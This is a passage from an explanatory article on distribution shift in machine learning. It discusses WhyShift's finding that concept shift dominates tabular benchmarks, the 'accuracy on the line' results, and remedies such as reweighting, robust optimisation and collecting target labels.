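The 87.2% figure covers only shifts that cause large drops in accuracy. Selecting pairs by lost accuracy probably favours changes in P(Y|X), because a covariate shift lowers accuracy only if it makes harder cases more common, whereas a concept shift can make previously correct answers wrong. In the running example, a threshold of 8 points would keep the swapped table, where accuracy falls by 60 points, and exclude the covariate shift, where the accuracy of "Y equals X" does not fall.

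Other benchmarks select tasks in a similar way. *Wilds* (2020), a collection of natural shifts, required a large gap between accuracy on source and target. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) included only tasks on which well-tuned models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Even so, on one of its tasks, predicting income across regions of the United States, the model lost only 1.25 points. The loss of 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico is therefore not typical of regional shifts in income prediction.

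Many of the pairs in WhyShift also share a source. Of the 169 pairs, 150 come from three census datasets, each with a single source state. California is the source for all 50 income pairs, so if incomes there depend on age or occupation in an unusual way, all 50 are affected.

The attribution method matters most for pairs near the 50% threshold. In about 17% of the selected pairs, P(Y|X) accounted for between 50% and 60% of the loss, and dividing the interaction differently could move some of them below half. In the earlier example where links became more common and less indicative of spam, the share due to P(Y|X) ranged from 62% to 100%, depending on which factor changed first. The conclusion seems robust for Nebraska and Louisiana, because Feng and colleagues used a different method and also attributed most of the loss to P(Y|X).

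As in the earlier spam example, DISDE can attribute losses from label shift to P(Y|X). This may matter for Puerto Rico, where 11% of people in the census data earn at least $50,000, compared with 41% in California. If this were a pure label shift, everyone's odds of a high income would be about a sixth of what they are in California, so someone with a 60% chance in California would have a 20% chance in Puerto Rico.

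Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main reason P(Y|X) changes so often in tabular data. The datasets have between 7 and 47 features, which leave out much of what determines a person's income. The English-proficiency result supports this explanation for one pair. It also means the 87.2% depends on which questions the census asked, and tables with more features might give a lower figure.

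### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the model that does best on source data is often also the best on the target. Across a wide range of models, target accuracy rose almost linearly with source accuracy. The pattern held on variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite pictures and on wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tissue images of Camelyon17.

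The line preserves the ranking of models, so improving a model on the source remains a sensible way to improve it on the target. Accuracy can still fall, as it does between younger and older Californians, where a whole set of models loses 11 points and still lies on a line with an R² of 0.84.

In WhyShift, the linear relationship between source and target accuracy held well only for the two pairs where changes in P(X) dominated. For Puerto Rico, R² was 0.19, and source accuracy was a poor guide to which model to use. The ranking of the algorithms changed considerably between pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the linear relationship fails when changes in P(Y|X) are strong.

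The relation is looser than that summary suggests. Taxi rides in Bogotá, with 100% of the loss due to P(Y|X), have a higher R² than accidents in Oregon, with 60%. The four predictors of the running example show why R² cannot identify the type of shift:

| Predictor | Source | Covariate shift | Swapped table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always spam** | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| **Never spam** | 50% | 32% | 50% |
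| **"Y equals X"** | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| **Opposite of X** | 20% | 20% | 80% |

For the pure covariate shift, R² is 0.74, because the two constant predictors are equally accurate on the source but not on the target. For the swapped table, which is a pure concept shift, R² is exactly 1, but the line slopes downwards, so the most accurate model on the source is the least accurate on the target.

Gardner and colleagues did find a linear relationship between source and target accuracy for tabular data, with a correlation of 0.81 across 15 tasks and 19 kinds of model. This is consistent with WhyShift because the correlation pools all the tasks, and some tasks are easier than others. If every model scored about 90% on one task and 60% on another, in both source and target, the pooled correlation would be high even if the ranking of models reversed within each task. Liu and colleagues' R² compares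 models on a single source-target pair, which is the comparison someone needs when choosing a model.

In TableShift, source accuracy and the change in P(Y) together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. P(Y) also changes under most covariate shifts and many concept shifts, so this result does not show that label shift caused the losses. Methods designed for label shift did not remove the relation between the change in P(Y) and target accuracy.

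Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. A model that memorises mislabelled examples can use such features to tell them apart, and it may then make new mistakes when those features change. Shortcut features that overshadow a more complex signal can have the same effect. Sanyal and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the target error of linear classifiers under these conditions. A negative slope is therefore not enough to show that the true relation between features and label has changed.

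### Images and text

Liu and colleagues conjecture that, unless label noise is severe, images and text suffer much less than tabular data from changes in P(Y|X). Someone who labels a photograph "dog" does so by looking at it, so the pixels contain nearly everything that determines the label. If annotators apply the same rule to source and target, P(Y|X) stays the same however different the pictures are. In census data, P(Y|X) can change between source and target because a person's income isn't a label that someone worked out from their age and occupation.

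Two results from earlier sections support the conjecture for images. When Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to an ordinary network trained on satellite pictures, almost none of its loss of 7.4 points came from the label given the network's features. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the loss on Camelyon17 to P(X), assuming that the image causes the label. (Camelyon17 is also one of the datasets where Miller and colleagues found a weaker line, so a weak line can occur even when P(X) seems to be responsible.)

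But DISDE can miss changes in P(Y|X) where the datasets don't overlap. Two census samples usually include many similar people, whereas pictures from two hospitals may be easy to tell apart by their colours alone. Part of the difference between image and tabular data could therefore come from the method.

The conjecture also depends on how people produce the labels. It fits labels that a doctor assigns by looking at the image better than it fits the biopsy results and differing grading scales discussed earlier. The fit depends on whether the input contains what determines the label, and the format of the data is only a rough guide to that.

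Text often omits information that determines the right answer. The correct answer to "Who won the last men's football World Cup?" was France in 2021 and Argentina in 2023. If X contains only the words, this is a change in P(Y|X), but if X also includes the date, it is a change in P(X). In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide shifts in language models into observable and unobservable parts and argue that established methods address only the observable part. The omitted variables can then distort both evaluation and training, much as a missing column does in tabular data.

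Natural shifts in language can also severely reduce a model's performance. *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* describes a 2026 study by Parker Seegmiller and Sarah Masud Preum, who trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts and tested them under 192 natural shifts between periods, user groups and regions. Performance fell by 73% on average. The prompts clearly differed, but different groups may also want different responses to the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss comes from P(X).

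Turning a table into text does not remove the problem either. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) rewrote each row of the three census datasets as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]". A pretrained language model converted the sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a small network made predictions from them. They tested this on 7,650 pairs of states. Among the pairs where the best method led by more than one point, the embeddings performed best in 85% for income and 78% for changes of address, but only 45% for public health insurance. The language model may add useful background knowledge, but the sentences contain no more information about a person than the original row.

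### Whether covariate shift predicts concept shift

Unlabelled target data show how far P(X) has moved but not how far P(Y|X) has. If the two tended to move together, the shift in P(X) would give a rough estimate of the shift in P(Y|X). The swapped table shows that they don't always move together, but they might still do so for the shifts that usually occur in a particular field.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for such a pattern in two large projects that repeated social science experiments at many sites. Their data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The features were mostly demographic, such as age, education and political ideology, and the quantity estimated was usually the average effect of a treatment. For each pair of sites, they used the full data from the first and only the features from the second to compute a range that should contain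 the second site's estimate.

Ranges that assumed no shift contained the estimate too rarely, and so did ranges that corrected for covariate shift. P(Y|X) must therefore also have differed between the laboratories, even though they had followed the same protocol. Jin and colleagues cite a similar result from welfare-to-work experiments, where differences in the features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

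They then standardised each shift by the variability of what it affects. On this scale, the change in P(Y|X) was often smaller than the change in P(X). Both findings can be true. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The participants at the second site are one standard deviation older, which raises the effect by 0.02, and unrecorded differences raise it by another 0.1. Age explains only a sixth of the total change of 0.12. But in standardised units the change in age is 1 and the unexplained change is 0.1, so the covariate shift is ten times as large.

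Analysts can therefore treat the standardised size of the observed shift as a limit on the change in P(Y|X) and widen the range accordingly, instead of correcting for the shift and assuming that nothing else has changed. Ranges that Jin and colleagues built this way contained the target estimates about as often as they should, and were much narrower than ranges that allowed for the worst possible change in P(Y|X).

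Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random influences disturb the whole distribution without favouring any direction, while the random assignment of treatments stays fixed. This assumption is plausible for laboratories trying to copy one another's experiments. It is less plausible if one site recruits students and another only middle-aged people, a case Jin and colleagues themselves exclude. A spammer who deliberately changes how links relate to spam would also violate it. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a small concept shift between California and Puerto Rico.

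### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

The three DISDE terms correspond to the repairs described earlier: reweighting, new labels or features, and data on unfamiliar cases. WhyShift and later studies give some evidence on how well such repairs work.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is one alternative to reweighting for shifts in P(X), and it needs no target data. It trains a model for the worst case among all distributions close to the source. In WhyShift, DRO did well on some pairs and badly on others, and its results depended heavily on how it was configured. Namkoong attributes this to the method choosing a worst case that does not resemble real targets. Ensembles of decision trees had competitive target accuracy in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other models between source and target. They were probably better on the target only because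 they were better on the source.

When P(Y|X) changes because a feature is missing, collecting that feature can remove much of the loss, as English proficiency did for Puerto Rico. Zeng and colleagues tried an easier approach and added Wikipedia's description of each state's economy to the embeddings. After fine-tuning, this improved the F1 score for public health insurance by 1.4 points on average. F1 is a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

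*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested causal techniques on many tabular datasets and found no way to use them to improve accuracy in new domains. The reason for choosing features by their causal role is that P(Y|X) should stay the same if X contains all the direct causes of Y and the mechanism does not change. The paper concludes that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for such data. Tables that lack important causes, as the census data seem to, would violate them.

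Labels from the target are the most direct remedy for a change in P(Y|X), and even a few can help a lot. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their small network on 32 labelled examples from each target. For public health insurance, this raised performance by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest loss due to P(Y|X). Target labels also help in choosing between models. In WhyShift, selecting each algorithm's configuration by its accuracy on target data instead of source data clearly improved both DRO and tree ensembles for Puerto Rico. With 64 labels, Zeng and colleagues got better results on two of the three datasets by splitting the labels evenly between fine-tuning and selection than by using them all for selection.

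Which examples receive labels also matters. Liu and colleagues trained one model on the source and one on the target, weighting both towards the kinds of people found in both populations. They then fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the models' predictions, which identified the group of college graduates in management, business and education described earlier. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. Finding the group required labelled target data, so a developer would have to label a random sample first, then label more people from the groups where the two models disagree.
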